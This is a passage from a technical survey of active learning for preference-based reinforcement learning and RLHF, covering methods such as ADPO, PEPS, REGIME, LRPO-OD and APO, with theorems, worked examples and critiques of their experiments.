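ADPO has a higher average score than DPO while using 52% of the labels, but this is weak evidence for its selection rule. DPO nearly reaches its final score with 35,700 labels, so most of the reduction in labels is possible without selection. ADPO's lead comes entirely from TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common falsehoods. On the other five tests together, ADPO does slightly worse than DPO. When ADPO doesn't train on its own predictions (pseudo-labels), it uses more labels than the early-stopped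 DPO run and scores lower, so any gain comes from that training. None of the six tests measures whether people prefer the model's responses.

Pseudo-labels can also make a model worse. With the threshold at 1.0, ADPO used only 16,000 labels and scored 20.4 on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, below the starting model's 27.9.

Later results conflict on whether selection helps. *ActiveDPO* (2025) uses a selection criterion based on theory and reports efficient learning across several language models and datasets. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (2026) found little or no benefit over random sampling in online DPO. It tested a method that chose prompts by entropy, a measure of unpredictability, and then filtered response pairs by their difference in estimated reward. The paper attributes the result to the variety of responses the current policy already produces and to how much modern models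 have learned before this training begins. The experiments covered several automatic judges but only small models and one selection method, so they do not rule out that a better method would help.

### Feeding estimated rewards to a standard algorithm

A threshold can also separate the questions from the learning algorithm altogether. Wang, Liu and Jin (2023), in *Is RLHF More Difficult than Standard RL?*, place an interface between the rater and an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm that expects numerical rewards. The interface keeps a confidence set of reward functions and one fixed trajectory $\tau_0$, which comes from a random policy. When the algorithm requests the reward of a trajectory $\tau$, the interface does one of three things:

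- If it has already labelled $\tau$, it returns the same number.
- If all functions in the confidence set agree closely on the gap between $\tau$ and $\tau_0$, it returns that gap.
- Otherwise it asks the rater to compare $\tau$ with $\tau_0$ many times, converts the share of wins into a gap, and removes the reward functions that do not fit.

If $\tau$ wins 73 of 100 comparisons with $\tau_0$, the Bradley–Terry model gives a reward gap of $\log(73/27) \approx 1.0$ between them. The reward of $\tau_0$ itself is an unknown constant that does not affect which policy is best.

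Theorem 4 (2023) assumes a known preference curve with slope at least $1/\kappa$ and a reward class that contains the true function. The learning algorithm must find a policy with suboptimality $\epsilon$ even when every reward is off by up to $g$. With the interface, it then needs no more episodes than it would with such rewards, and the number of questions is of order

$$\frac{\kappa^2D^2}{g^2}$$

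up to logarithmic factors. One factor of $D$, the eluder dimension of the reward class with constants added, comes from the number of trajectories that can still surprise the interface. The rest is the number of repetitions for each of them.

The number of questions does not depend on how many episodes the learning algorithm uses, but it can be larger than that number. In a problem with 100 states, 4 actions, 10 steps and a target of $\epsilon = 0.1$, where the rater compares single actions in single states, the bounds are 40 million episodes and, with $\kappa = 5.1$, 41 billion questions, ignoring constants and logarithms. These bounds are probably loose, since about 20 million comparisons would measure the reward of each of the 400 state–action pairs to within a standard error of 0.01.

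For whole trajectories and linear rewards, the number of questions is of order $\kappa^2d^3/\epsilon^2$, a bound that RPO later improved. Wang and colleagues also modify one optimistic algorithm directly instead of using the interface, which lowers the dependence on $D$ from cubic to linear, apart from a factor of $\log N$. But the agent then asks in every round, so the number of questions also grows with the difficulty of learning the environment.

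### Costs, unsure raters and unknown constants

All of these bounds count questions equally. If each question subtracts $c$ from the reward, the total loss is of order $T^{1-a} + cT^{2a}$. For a fixed $c$, the best choice is $a = 1/3$, which gives $T^{2/3}$. Ji and colleagues cite a 2023 result by Tucker and colleagues with the same rate for ordinary bandits in which the learner incurs a penalty for observing a reward. But some questions take more effort than others, since a rater may need seconds to compare two short clips and an hour to compare two proofs. An agent could divide the disagreement about a pair by the effort needed to compare it, but the theorems above do not cover such a rule.

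The rules also assume that raters are as reliable on the selected pairs as the preference curve predicts. The agent selects pairs that are unusual given its data, and these may also be unfamiliar to the rater. Suppose the true gap is 1 and the rater guesses on half of the selected pairs. The better response then wins 62% of the time instead of 73%, and the agent estimates a gap of 0.47. $V_t$ gives guesses full weight, so the agent stops asking as soon as it would with a reliable rater. A related problem arises when the same question is asked many times, as in the interface of Wang and colleagues. When discussing rankings, they doubt that one person would judge several copies of the same pair independently.

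The thresholds depend on constants that the agent does not know. Wu and Sun's rule depends on $\kappa$ and $B$ through $\sigma_r$, and AURORA requires a valid confidence radius. Wang and colleagues prove that even unlimited answers may not determine the best policy if the agent does not know which of two preference curves the rater follows. For example, a win rate of 73% means a gap of 1 under Bradley–Terry but only 0.46 under the linear curve $(1+z)/2$.

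APPO is especially sensitive to its assumed gap. Assuming half the true gap makes the bound on questions four times as large as necessary, while assuming twice the true gap may make the agent stop asking too early. With a true gap of 0.05, the agent could then lose 0.05 in every later round and never correct the mistake, because it changes its estimate only after a question. Ji and colleagues suggest a grid search when the gap is unknown, but each trial value needs its own answers. For ADPO they tried four thresholds, and the highest threshold used 43,000 labels, more than the 32,000 in the reported result.

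## Exploring first and asking for comparisons afterwards

A query threshold reduces the number of questions, but the rater must still be available throughout exploration. A two-stage scheme avoids this. The agent first explores the environment without a reward and stores what it learns. It then chooses which behaviour to show the rater, collects the answers in one batch, fits a reward and plans a policy.

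Suppose a delivery robot works in a building with 10,000 locations, and its owner cares only about delivery time and collisions. The robot may need millions of steps to learn the layout, and it cannot learn this from the owner's answers. The answers are needed only to determine two weights, one for delivery time and one for collisions. If the robot asks a question in every round, the number of questions grows with the size of the building, whereas in the two-stage scheme it can depend on the two weights alone. The robot still has to explore because, as Schlaginhaufen and colleagues note, a learner can compare only trajectories that it has reached.

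### Reaching every state with an artificial reward

Xu and colleagues (2020) find the best action one state at a time, beginning with the last step. Their first algorithm, PPS (Preference-based Policy Search), assumes a simulator that can place the agent in any state. In each state, PPS runs a dueling bandit whose options are the available actions. To compare two actions, the agent takes each once, follows the best policy found so far until the end of the episode, and shows the rater the two partial trajectories. PPS keeps the winning action and moves on to earlier states.

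If the agent loses at most $\epsilon/H$ with each action, it loses at most $\epsilon$ over $H$ steps. Finding an action that good among $A$ options takes about $AH^2/\epsilon^2$ comparisons, so $S$ states take on the order of

$$\frac{H^2SA}{\epsilon^2}$$

comparisons, up to logarithmic factors (Corollary 4). Each comparison uses up to $2H$ simulator steps, which adds a factor of $H$ to the number of steps. The result assumes that values lie between 0 and 1 and that a better policy's winning probability exceeds one half by at least a constant times the difference in value. The best of three policies must also beat the worst at least as often as it beats the middle one, and at least as often as the middle one beats the worst. No algorithm can guarantee fewer than the order of $SA/\epsilon^2$ comparisons, so PPS is within a factor of $H^2$ of the best possible.

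Without a simulator, the agent has to find its way to a state before it can try anything there. PEPS (Preference-based Exploration and Policy Search) uses an artificial reward of 1 for reaching the target state and 0 elsewhere, which a standard reinforcement learning algorithm can maximise. Each time the agent arrives, it tries one of the two actions under comparison, and after two arrivals it asks the rater. The bound on comparisons stays the same as with the simulator (Corollary 6), but the number of steps rises to the order of

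$$\frac{H^3S^2A}{\epsilon^3} + \frac{H^3S^4A}{\epsilon}.$$

For 100 states and $\epsilon = 0.1$, this is about 100,000 times as many steps as with the simulator, ignoring constants and logarithms. A second version keeps collecting comparisons until its exploration budget runs out, instead of stopping once it has found a good enough action. This lowers the first term by a factor of $H/\epsilon$ but raises the number of comparisons by a factor of $S/H$.

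PEPS still collects comparisons while it explores. PEPS2, a variant in the appendix, separates the two stages. It first learns a policy for reaching each state and estimates how often that policy succeeds, and only then starts collecting comparisons. It allows larger errors in states that are hard to reach, because mistakes there rarely matter. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback without Reward Inference* (2024) also runs a dueling bandit in each state, but collects comparisons less often. The agent tries each of two actions on $M$ visits to the state, and the rater then compares the two batches of trajectories, so a single lucky trajectory has less influence on the answer.

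Xu and colleagues tested PEPS on a grid of 16 cells and on random problems with 20 states, using a program as the rater. In both settings, PEPS found better policies than DPS and an older method. With a nearly perfect rater, it almost always found the exact optimum on the grid. Comparing final policies puts DPS at a disadvantage, because DPS aims for low regret.

In all these versions, the number of answers needed still grows with the number of states, because the agent learns the best action in each state separately. It cannot use an answer about one corridor to choose actions in the next. Avoiding this growth requires a reward based on features that many states share.

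### Asking whether an action is good

*Provably Feedback-Efficient Reinforcement Learning via Active Reward Learning* (Kong and Yang, 2022) uses such features, but its rater labels a single state and action as good or bad instead of making comparisons. Every action's true reward is 1 or 0, and the rater gives the correct label with probability above $\frac12+\Delta$. An expert who is right at least 80% of the time corresponds to $\Delta = 0.3$.

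In the first stage, the agent has no reward and maximises a bonus for visiting state–action pairs it knows little about. In the second, it chooses questions from the pairs it has visited, separately for each of the $H$ steps:

1. It considers all functions that could describe the rater's chance of answering "good" and that nearly agree on the pairs already chosen.
2. It adds the pair on which two of these functions differ most.
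3. After choosing all the pairs, it sends them to the rater in one batch.
4. It fits a function to the labels by least squares and sets the reward to 1 wherever the predicted chance of "good" exceeds one half.

For linear functions, the disagreement in step 2 is proportional to the uncertainty $\|\phi\|_{V^{-1}}$. It does not depend on the labels, so the agent can choose every question in advance.

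Let $D$ measure the complexity of the function class. It is the larger of the eluder dimension and a measure based on how many functions are needed to approximate the class, and it is of order $d$ for linear functions. The disagreements over $n$ chosen pairs add up to at most the order of $D\sqrt n$. The agent always picks the largest one, and no pair's disagreement ever grows, so after $n$ choices every remaining disagreement is at most of order $D/\sqrt n$. Once it falls below $\Delta$, every prediction is on the correct side of one half. The total number of questions is therefore of order

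$$\frac{HD^2}{\Delta^2}$$

up to logarithmic factors (Theorem 2). The target $\epsilon$ does not appear because the learned reward is exactly right on the stored pairs, with high probability. A more accurate policy takes more exploration but no more labels. With finitely many states, exploration takes on the order of $H^4SA/\epsilon^2 + H^3S^2A/\epsilon$ episodes.

The margin $\Delta$ is a strong assumption, since a single action that the rater finds borderline violates it. The bound is also loose when every state–action pair has its own weight. With 400 pairs and $\Delta = 0.3$, the bound is about 1.8 million labels per step, ignoring constants and logarithms. Asking about each pair 50 times and taking the majority would get all 400 right with at least 95% probability, using 20,000 labels.

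In simulations with a linear reward, the agent needed about 70 labels to come within 0.02 of the best policy, compared with about 200 without the selection rule. In a setting with $\Delta = 0.05$, it came within 0.01 after about 2,000 steps and 150 labels. The bound would give more labels than that even for a problem with one feature and one step. The gap arises partly because a policy can be good before every label is right. Kong and Yang leave tests with neural networks to future work. They also show that the rule works on an existing dataset, where the agent plans pessimistically and the bound on the number of questions is the same.

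### REGIME: choosing what to compare before asking anything

Zhan, Uehara and colleagues (2023), in *Provable Reward-Agnostic Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, return to comparisons of whole trajectories. Their algorithm, REGIME, proceeds as follows:

1. It explores until it has a model of the environment that is accurate on average along the path of any policy.
2. In this model, it finds the two policies with the largest uncertainty $\|\phi(\pi)-\phi(\pi')\|_{\bar V^{-1}}$, adds the pair to the design matrix $\bar V$ as if it had already compared them, and repeats this $n$ times.
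3. It runs each pair of policies once in the real environment and stores the trajectories.
4. The rater judges all $n$ pairs, in parallel if several people are available.
5. It fits the reward by maximum likelihood and returns the best policy for the estimate.

Suppose the reward again depends on politeness and accuracy, and each pair can differ by one unit of either. With $\lambda = 1$, REGIME alternates between the two features, so 24 comparisons leave an uncertainty of $1/\sqrt{13} = 0.28$ about each. The earlier agent, which asked all 24 of its questions about politeness, had an uncertainty of 0.2 about politeness and 1 about accuracy.

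The proof needs neither optimism nor pessimism. Since $\hat\pi$ is the best policy for the estimate $\hat\theta$, its true loss is at most

$$\langle\phi(\pi^*)-\phi(\hat\pi),\ \theta^*-\hat\theta\rangle \le \|\phi(\pi^*)-\phi(\hat\pi)\|_{\bar V^{-1}}\,\|\theta^*-\hat\theta\|_{\bar V},$$

apart from errors in the model. REGIME chose the most uncertain pair each time, so the uncertainty about $\pi^*$ and $\hat\pi$ was never larger than that of the chosen pair. By the elliptical potential lemma, it ends up at most of order $\sqrt{d/n}$. The second factor is the confidence radius, of order $\kappa\sqrt d$. In an offline dataset, good coverage of the best policy is an assumption, while here the agent creates it.

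Theorem 1 (2023) assumes a Bradley–Terry rater, linear rewards, and bounded features and weights. Leaving out logarithms, the episode length and the bounds on features and weights, REGIME reaches suboptimality $\epsilon$ with

$$\frac{S^2Ad + \kappa^2d^2}{\epsilon^2}\ \text{ pairs of trajectories} \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{\kappa^2d^2}{\epsilon^2}\ \text{ comparisons}$$

in an environment with finitely many states. The algorithm of Pacchiano and colleagues asks in every round, so it needs the first number of both. (The paper prints $\kappa$ with $2R$ in the exponent, but its definition gives the usual $2+e^R+e^{-R}$.) The narrower confidence set from 2025 would replace $\kappa^2$ with $\kappa$.

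The stored trajectories do not depend on any reward, so the agent can reuse them for every task whose reward is linear in the same features. For ten tasks, the agent explores only once, but the rater has to judge the same pairs ten times, by a different standard each time. Kong and Yang's exploration data can also serve several tasks, and the number of episodes grows only as a power of the logarithm of the number of tasks.

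The number of comparisons does not depend on the number of states. If the environment is linear as well, a variant of REGIME needs a number of trajectories that is polynomial in $d$ and also does not depend on the number of states. This variant treats each feature at each step as an artificial reward, so a policy's average features become ordinary values that it can estimate by regression from stored data, without learning a full model.

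### The search over pairs of policies

Step 2 is the intractable part. It is the same kind of search that makes optimistic algorithms impractical, and Wu and Sun cite it as an example. Zhan and colleagues suggest gradient ascent on two neural network policies. Since each average feature is the value of an artificial reward, standard policy-gradient methods can estimate the gradient inside the learned model. However, the gradient is zero if both policies start identical, and ascent from other starting points can end at a local maximum instead of the exact maximum that the theorem assumes.

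An approximate search would also work if the chosen pair always had at least $1/c$ of the largest possible uncertainty, but the same proof would then require $c^2$ times as many comparisons. The pure-exploration variant of RPO similarly avoids an exact search by planning for a random reward, and needs about $d$ times as many comparisons as an exact search would. REGIME does its search before the rater arrives, so a slow search does not keep the rater waiting.

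### Counts for an environment with 100 states

The table uses 100 states, 4 actions, $\epsilon = 0.1$, $R = 1$ and $\Delta = 0.3$. It leaves out constants, logarithms and all powers of $H$, and sets the constant in Xu and colleagues' assumption to $1/\kappa$. The reward has either 10 weights or a separate weight for each of the 400 state–action pairs.

| Method | The rater judges | Trajectories or pairs, 10 weights | Questions, 10 weights | Questions, 400 weights |
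|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pacchiano and colleagues | Trajectories | 40 million | 40 million | 2 billion |
| PEPS | Partial trajectories | 5 billion | 1 million | 1 million |
| Kong and Yang | Single actions, good or bad | 440,000 | 1,100 | 1.8 million |
| REGIME | Trajectories | 40 million | 260,000 | 410 million |

With 10 weights, the algorithm of Pacchiano and colleagues needs about 155 times as many answers as REGIME for the same number of trajectories. With 400 weights the factor is only 5, because the reward is then about as complex as the environment. PEPS does not benefit from a simple reward, but its count grows only linearly with the number of state–action pairs, so it has the lowest bound in the last column. Kong and Yang's method needs so few labels mainly because of the margin. It also explores less, partly because its bound is for a reward fixed in advance, whereas REGIME's model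 must be accurate for every policy.

Including the omitted powers of $H$ can change these ratios. If features and weights have length at most 1, REGIME's theorem contains a factor of $H^5$, partly because REGIME learns separate weights for each step. With 10 steps, the 260,000 comparisons become 26 billion. The regret bound of Pacchiano and colleagues, which also includes $H$, gives about 70 billion, so the saving shrinks to less than a factor of 3. The saving grows with the number of states, which appears only in the bound of Pacchiano and colleagues.

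### Comparing single actions

The factor $\kappa^2$ grows exponentially with the total reward of a trajectory. Zhan and colleagues avoid this with a variant in which the rater compares single actions, as in their offline guarantee. The exponent then contains only the largest advantage, which is the most reward that one action can lose. If a trip takes 30 steps, each worth up to 1, then $R = 30$ and $\kappa$ is about $10^{13}$. If no wrong turn reduces the total reward by more than 2, because the driver can always turn back, the corresponding constant is 9.5.

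For each step, the agent picks two policies whose actions differ most in the directions it has not yet measured. It follows one of them to that step, draws an action from each, and asks the rater to compare the two actions. After fitting the advantages, it takes the action with the highest estimate in every state. Theorem 3 bounds the number of comparisons per step by the order of $\kappa_{\mathrm{adv}}^2d^2/\epsilon^2$, leaving out the same factors as before, where $\kappa_{\mathrm{adv}}$ is the constant for the largest advantage. The proof assumes a known environment, but according to the paper, the same exploration step would handle an unknown one.

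This variant separates the reward from the environment less fully, because it assumes that advantages are linear in $d$ known features, and advantages depend on the layout as well as the reward. In a maze with a single reward at the exit, one feature describes the reward, but whether to turn left at a junction depends on where the walls are. The agent may therefore need many more features for advantages than for rewards, and a new layout can require new comparisons.

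### The cost of exploring without a reward

None of these methods limits regret during exploration. REGIME runs pairs of policies because they differ, even if they perform badly. If the agent explores for $n$ rounds and then uses its final policy until round $T$, its regret is on the order of $n + T/\sqrt n$. The best choice of $n$ gives $T^{2/3}$, compared with $\sqrt T$ for the online algorithms. Over a million rounds, that is 10,000 against 1,000, ignoring constants. The extra regret hardly matters in a simulator, but it does matter when a robot can break or when users see the trajectories.

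The agent also spends effort on states that no good policy visits. Suppose a building has ten rooms, each with an unknown reward, and the first few hundred answers would show that nine are poor. An adaptive agent would then stop comparing the poor rooms with one another. REGIME chooses all its comparisons before it receives any answers, and if it covers all pairs of rooms equally, four out of five comparisons are between two poor rooms.

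Fixing the pairs in advance also makes large reward gaps harder to handle. REGIME looks for policies with very different features, and such policies often have very different rewards. It therefore cannot move to the steep part of the preference curve as online algorithms can. At $R = 10$, the factor $\kappa^2$ in REGIME's bound is about 490 million.

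## Choosing a batch of comparisons by experimental design

REGIME collects all its comparisons at once, so it cannot use any answer to choose the next question. An agent that queries a rater after every round can use earlier answers, but the rater has to wait between questions. If planning a policy takes ten minutes and an answer takes five seconds, a rater who answers one question per round is on call for 25 hours to give 150 answers, which is less than 13 minutes of work. A second rater would not speed this up. Schlaginhaufen and colleagues therefore collect questions in batches that several people can answer in parallel, and the agent still uses the answers to one batch to choose the next.

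The agent has to choose all the questions in a batch before it sees any answers. If it picks the most uncertain pairs, it may ask nearly the same question many times, because pairs that resemble an uncertain pair are also uncertain.

### The determinant of the design matrix

D-optimal design, a method from the statistics of experiments, chooses the comparisons in a batch jointly to maximise the determinant of $V_t$. With $d$ features, the volume of the confidence ellipsoid is proportional to $\rho_t^d/\sqrt{\det V_t}$, so for a given radius $\rho_t$, a larger determinant leaves a smaller set of plausible reward functions.

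Finding the best batch is a hard combinatorial problem, but a greedy method comes close. It repeatedly adds the comparison that raises the determinant most, then updates $V_t$, which can be done without knowing the answers to the comparisons.

Suppose responses again differ in politeness and accuracy, with $\lambda = 1$ and three candidate pairs. Pairs A and B are near-duplicates, and the responses within each differ mainly in politeness. The responses in pair C differ only in accuracy. The table gives the determinant that results from adding each pair.

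| Candidate | Feature difference | Added to an empty batch | Added after A | Added after A and C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (2, 0) | **5** | 9 | **18** |
| B | (1.9, 0.1) | 4.62 | 8.66 | 17.27 |
| C | (0, 1) | 2 | **10** | 15 |

At the start, A and B have the highest scores, so an agent that picks the top two asks about both, which leaves its uncertainty about accuracy at 1.00. The greedy method picks A first. B then adds less than C, so the method picks C next, which lowers the uncertainty about accuracy to 0.71. If a third question is allowed, it picks A again.

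With many questions, the best allocation here gives half of them to A, half to C and none to B. A 1960 theorem by Kiefer and Wolfowitz explains why this allocation is good for every candidate. If $n$ comparisons follow the D-optimal proportions and there are $d$ features, no candidate pair has an uncertainty above $\sqrt{d/n}$, and no other proportions give a lower maximum. For 10 features and 1,000 comparisons, the limit is 0.1.

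The greedy method achieves at least $1-1/e$, or about 63%, of the largest possible gain in $\log\det V_t$ for the same number of questions. The proof relies on diminishing returns, meaning that the gain from adding $x$, which is $\log(1+\|x\|^2_{V_t^{-1}})$, never increases as the batch grows. In the example, A adds 1.61 the first time and 0.59 if the agent asks about it again straight away.

Schlaginhaufen and colleagues state the guarantee for $\lambda > 1$. Diminishing returns hold for any positive $\lambda$, but when $\lambda$ is at least 1, $\log\det V_t$ cannot be negative, so the 63% applies to the whole logarithm as well as to the gain. The guarantee is weaker for the determinant itself. If the best batch multiplies the determinant by 100, the greedy batch is guaranteed to multiply it by only about 18.

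### LRPO-OD: collecting pairs until they are worth a batch

Schlaginhaufen and colleagues combine this selection with RPO, their algorithm that plans for randomly drawn rewards. The result is LRPO-OD, which stands for lazy randomised preference optimisation with optimal design. One batch goes as follows:

1. The agent asks the RL oracle for a good policy under its current reward estimate. This policy is the comparator for the whole batch.
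2. In each round, the agent draws a new reward, plans for it, runs the resulting policy and the comparator, and stores the two trajectories. It adds their feature difference to a provisional matrix $W$, as if the rater had already compared them.
3. It stops collecting when the determinant of $W$ has grown by a factor of $1+C$ since the start of the batch, for a chosen constant $C > 0$.
4. It returns to the matrix $V$ of questions it has really asked and greedily adds stored pairs, with repeats allowed. It stops when the determinant of $V$ reaches that of $W$, or when it has chosen about as many questions as there are stored pairs.
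5. The raters answer these questions in parallel, and the agent refits the reward.

Waiting for the determinant to grow is called a lazy update, and the idea comes from a 2011 paper on linear bandits. The agent asks often at first, when a few pairs can double the determinant, and less often later. With $C = 1$, ten features and unit differences spread evenly over them, the next batch contains about 8 pairs after the first 100 pairs, and about 720 after the first 10,000.

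Theorem 4.1 (2025) assumes a Bradley–Terry rater, bounded linear rewards, an RL oracle and $\lambda > 1$. With high probability, the regret is of order

$$\sqrt{(1+C)\,\kappa d^3T}$$

up to logarithmic factors, the same as for RPO apart from constants. If no feature difference is longer than $L$, the number of batches is at most of order

$$\frac{d}{\log(1+C)}\,\log\Big(1+\frac{TL^2}{\lambda d}\Big).$$

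For $d = 10$, $T = 10{,}000$, $C = 1$ and $L = \lambda = 1$, this is about 100 batches. Raising $C$ to 3 halves the number and raises the regret bound by 41%. The printed proof assumes that the selected questions always increase the determinant at least as much as the full set of stored pairs would, but the greedy method does not ensure this. Using the 63% guarantee instead makes the bound on the number of batches about 1.6 times as large, but still logarithmic in $T$.

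Lazy updates save the rater's waiting time but not the agent's computing time, since the agent still calls the oracle in every round. Schlaginhaufen and colleagues list this as a limitation.

Experimental design reduces the number of questions only if some stored pairs are much more informative than others. Suppose a batch contains one pair with feature difference (2, 0), one with (0, 2) and eight with (0.5, 0). Asking about all ten raises the determinant from 1 to 35. Asking about (2, 0) twice and (0, 2) once raises it to 45, so three questions are enough to do better than asking about every pair. If the batch instead contains five pairs with (1, 0) and five with (0, 1), the agent needs to ask about all ten.

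In the worst case, choosing which pairs to compare does not help. Sekhari and colleagues prove that regret of order $\sqrt T$ requires on the order of $T$ questions, even with only two options and so only one pair to ask about.

The saving in the ten-pair example also relies on two independent answers to the same question, which may have to come from different people.

### A test on a simulated cart-pole

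Schlaginhaufen and colleagues tested their algorithms on cart-pole, a standard task in which the agent pushes a cart left or right to keep a pole upright. A program generated the preferences from the task's built-in reward, and PPO served as the RL oracle. Each of ten runs had 30 iterations, with 30 PPO steps and five new pairs of trajectories per iteration. RPO queried every pair, for a total of 150 queries per run.

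RPO, its lazy version and LRPO-OD all came close to the performance of PPO trained on the true reward. LRPO-OD performed best of the three and used far fewer preference queries. The pattern was the same in the pure-exploration variant, which evaluates only the final policy. For comparison, the agent trained on the true reward received 4.9 million reward values.

The experiment shows that the whole procedure runs with an ordinary planner and that the agent can skip many questions without harm. It is weak evidence for D-optimal selection, because no baseline used an equally small random subset of the pairs. If cart-pole requires fewer than 150 questions, random selection might save as many. The task also has a simple reward that PPO optimises easily, and a program answered the questions, so fatigue and shifting standards did not affect the answers. Schlaginhaufen and colleagues name harder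 tasks and feedback from people or language models as the next test.

### Selecting prompts from a pool

Developers of language models can choose which prompts to show raters, and they usually pick them at random. Das, Chakraborty and colleagues (2024) prove in *Active Preference Optimization for Sample Efficient RLHF* that random selection can leave an error that does not shrink with more questions, as long as the pool of prompts is much larger than the number of questions.

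Their example has $N$ prompts with two responses each. For every prompt, the better response's reward is higher by $\alpha/2$. The feature difference is $(1, 0)$ for $N-1$ common prompts and $(-\frac12, \frac{\sqrt3}{2})$ for one rare prompt. The true weight vector is $\alpha(\frac12, \frac{\sqrt3}{2})$, and the agent knows that its length is at most $\alpha$.

Suppose the agent draws 100 prompts at random from a pool of 10,000, and $\alpha = 2\log(N-1)$, which makes each gap about 9.2. With probability at least 98%, the agent never draws the rare prompt and the rater always prefers the better response. The maximum likelihood estimate is then $(\alpha, 0)$, which ranks the responses correctly for every prompt except the rare one, where the agent loses 9.2.

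One question about the rare prompt would almost certainly fix this. After one correct answer about each kind of prompt, the estimate points in the direction of the true weights, exactly halfway between the two feature differences. An agent that picks the most uncertain pair asks about both kinds within its first two questions.

The theorem is about the loss on the worst prompt. Random selection does very well here by the usual measure, average loss, which is 0.0009 over all 10,000 prompts. The example matters when a rare prompt is important, such as a medical emergency among everyday questions.

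The method that Das and colleagues propose, Active Preference Optimization (APO), picks the prompt and the two responses with the largest uncertainty in each round. Its design matrix weights past comparisons by the slope of the preference curve. At the end, APO averages its estimates from all rounds and picks the best response for that average. Theorem 4.3 (2024) assumes a Bradley–Terry rater and linear rewards with bounded features and weights. If we treat the bound on the weights as a constant, the loss on the worst prompt is at most of order

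$$d\sqrt{\kappa/T}$$

up to logarithmic factors, so a target of $\epsilon$ takes on the order of $\kappa d^2/\epsilon^2$ comparisons. This is a factor of $d$ fewer than for RPO. APO can search for the most uncertain pair directly because it chooses from a list of responses, whereas RPO has to search over policies.

In the practical version by Das and colleagues, the agent takes the $B$ most uncertain pairs at once and updates the design matrix only after the batch, so it loses the protection against near-duplicates. In the earlier table, this rule would choose A and B. Updating the matrix after each choice would avoid this with little extra work, since the update requires no answers.

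They tested this version on two language models. One was GPT-2, which was trained to write positive film reviews using preferences from a sentiment classifier. The reward model was more accurate when trained on 5% of the 5,000 comparisons, chosen by APO, than on 40% chosen at random. A policy trained on 10% chosen by APO beat one trained on a random 40% in 60% of cases.

APO also beat random selection in 60% of comparisons on Gemma-2b, a 2-billion-parameter model, using dialogue data from Anthropic. But Das and colleagues built the training pool to make careful selection matter more. Near-ties made up 56% of the pool, up from 43% in the source data, and clear-cut pairs made up 12.5%, down from 19%. They also used the same reward model to sort the pairs and to judge the final responses.

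### Selecting the rater

Raters differ in how well they know a subject, so a developer may also want to choose whom to ask. Liu, Shi and Sun (2024), in *Dual Active Learning for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, select the conversation and the rater together. All raters share the same reward weights, but each has a decisiveness $c$ for each subject, which multiplies the reward gap $z$ as in PSPL. A question with feature difference $x$ then adds

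$$c^2\,\sigma'(c\,z)\,x x^\top$$

to the information matrix, a version of $V_t$ that takes the slope of the preference curve into account. The agent estimates $z$ from the answers so far and picks the conversation and rater that raise the determinant of this matrix most.

The most decisive rater is not always the most informative one (Theorem 1). The table gives the factor $c^2\sigma'(cz)$ for two gaps.

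| Decisiveness $c$ | Gap of 1 | Gap of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 0.42 | 0.99 |
| 5 | 0.17 | 5.9 |
| 10 | 0.0045 | 20 |

When the gap is 1, a rater with $c = 10$ picks the better response 99.995% of the time, so there are hardly any errors to estimate the size of the gap from. A rater with $c = 2$ errs 12% of the time. The factor is largest when $cz$ is about 2.4, where the rater is right 92% of the time. Decisive raters are therefore most useful when the gap is small. Liu and colleagues take the theorem as a reason to include raters from outside a question's field. That follows only if outsiders apply the same standard with more noise. An outsider who consistently prefers the wrong legal advice would bias the estimate.

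Liu and colleagues point out that designs based on $V_t$ alone do not account for the slope of the preference curve. If a feature difference of 1 means a reward gap of 1, a difference of 10 adds 100 times as much to $V_t$, but its answer carries only about 1/43 as much information. LRPO-OD and the practical version of APO use $V_t$, so they can select pairs whose answers are almost certain.

By Theorem 2 (2024), the errors of the estimate approach a normal distribution whose covariance matrix has the smallest possible determinant. Choosing only the conversations or only the raters can at best match this determinant. The theorem assumes bounded features and weights, known decisiveness for every rater and subject, and candidate pairs that together can measure every feature direction. It applies in the limit of infinitely many answers from a fixed pool, where raters judge the same conversations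 repeatedly. With a pessimistic choice of policy, the suboptimality falls as $1/\sqrt T$, up to logarithmic factors (Theorem 3).

Liu and colleagues report that their method estimates rewards more accurately than the baselines in simulations and on several preference datasets. One dataset records who gave each answer, so they could use it to estimate how decisive the raters were. The batch version takes the top $K$ combinations without updating the matrix between picks, so near-duplicates can fill a batch here too.

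### Using the position of the error bar

D-optimal design tries to measure every direction well, even when the agent already knows which response is better. Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, argue that the agent should also consider where each error bar lies. As in AURORA, uncertainty about a gap no longer matters once every plausible value has the same sign. Their greedy rule asks about the pair with the highest value of

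$$\text{error bar} - |\text{estimated gap}|.$$

Suppose three pairs have estimated gaps of 3, 0.1 and 0.5, with error bars of 2, 0.2 and 1. A rule that picks the widest error bar chooses the first pair, although its better response is already clear. A rule that picks the smallest estimated gap chooses the second, where little uncertainty remains. The new rule scores each pair by its error bar minus its estimated gap, which gives −1, 0.1 and 0.5, so the agent asks about the third pair.

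Zhao and Jun want to rank every pair in a pool correctly with probability at least $1-\delta$. The difficulty of this task depends on

$$K = \min_w\ \max_x\ \frac{\|x\|^2_{H(w)^{-1}}}{\langle\theta^*, x\rangle^2}, \qquad H(w) = \sum_x w_x\,\sigma'(\langle\theta^*, x\rangle)\,x x^\top,$$

where $w_x$ is the share of questions about pair $x$. After $n$ answers, the error bar for $x$ is roughly $\|x\|_{H(w)^{-1}}/\sqrt n$, and it must be smaller than the true gap. The agent therefore needs about $K$ answers, up to constants and logarithms, if it divides them in the best way.

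A second algorithm approaches this allocation without knowing the true weights. It works in rounds and drops each pair from its target list once the better response is clear. If answers follow a linear reward through a known curve and no pair is an exact tie, the number of labels is of order $K$ plus terms for the initial estimates, up to logarithms (Theorem 2, 2026). For Bradley–Terry raters, $K$ is at most $\kappa/8$ times the corresponding quantity in a lower bound for any method (Theorem 4). This factor is below 1 at $R = 1$ but about 2,800 at $R = 10$, so the result is close to optimal only for a small reward range.

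The terms for the initial estimates can also be far larger than $K$. With 10 features, 1,000 pairs, $R = 1$ and $\delta = 0.05$, the warm-up formula requires more than 4 million labels. At the end, the algorithm repeats all the questions from its main rounds, because the confidence bound holds only if earlier answers do not influence which pairs the agent asks about.

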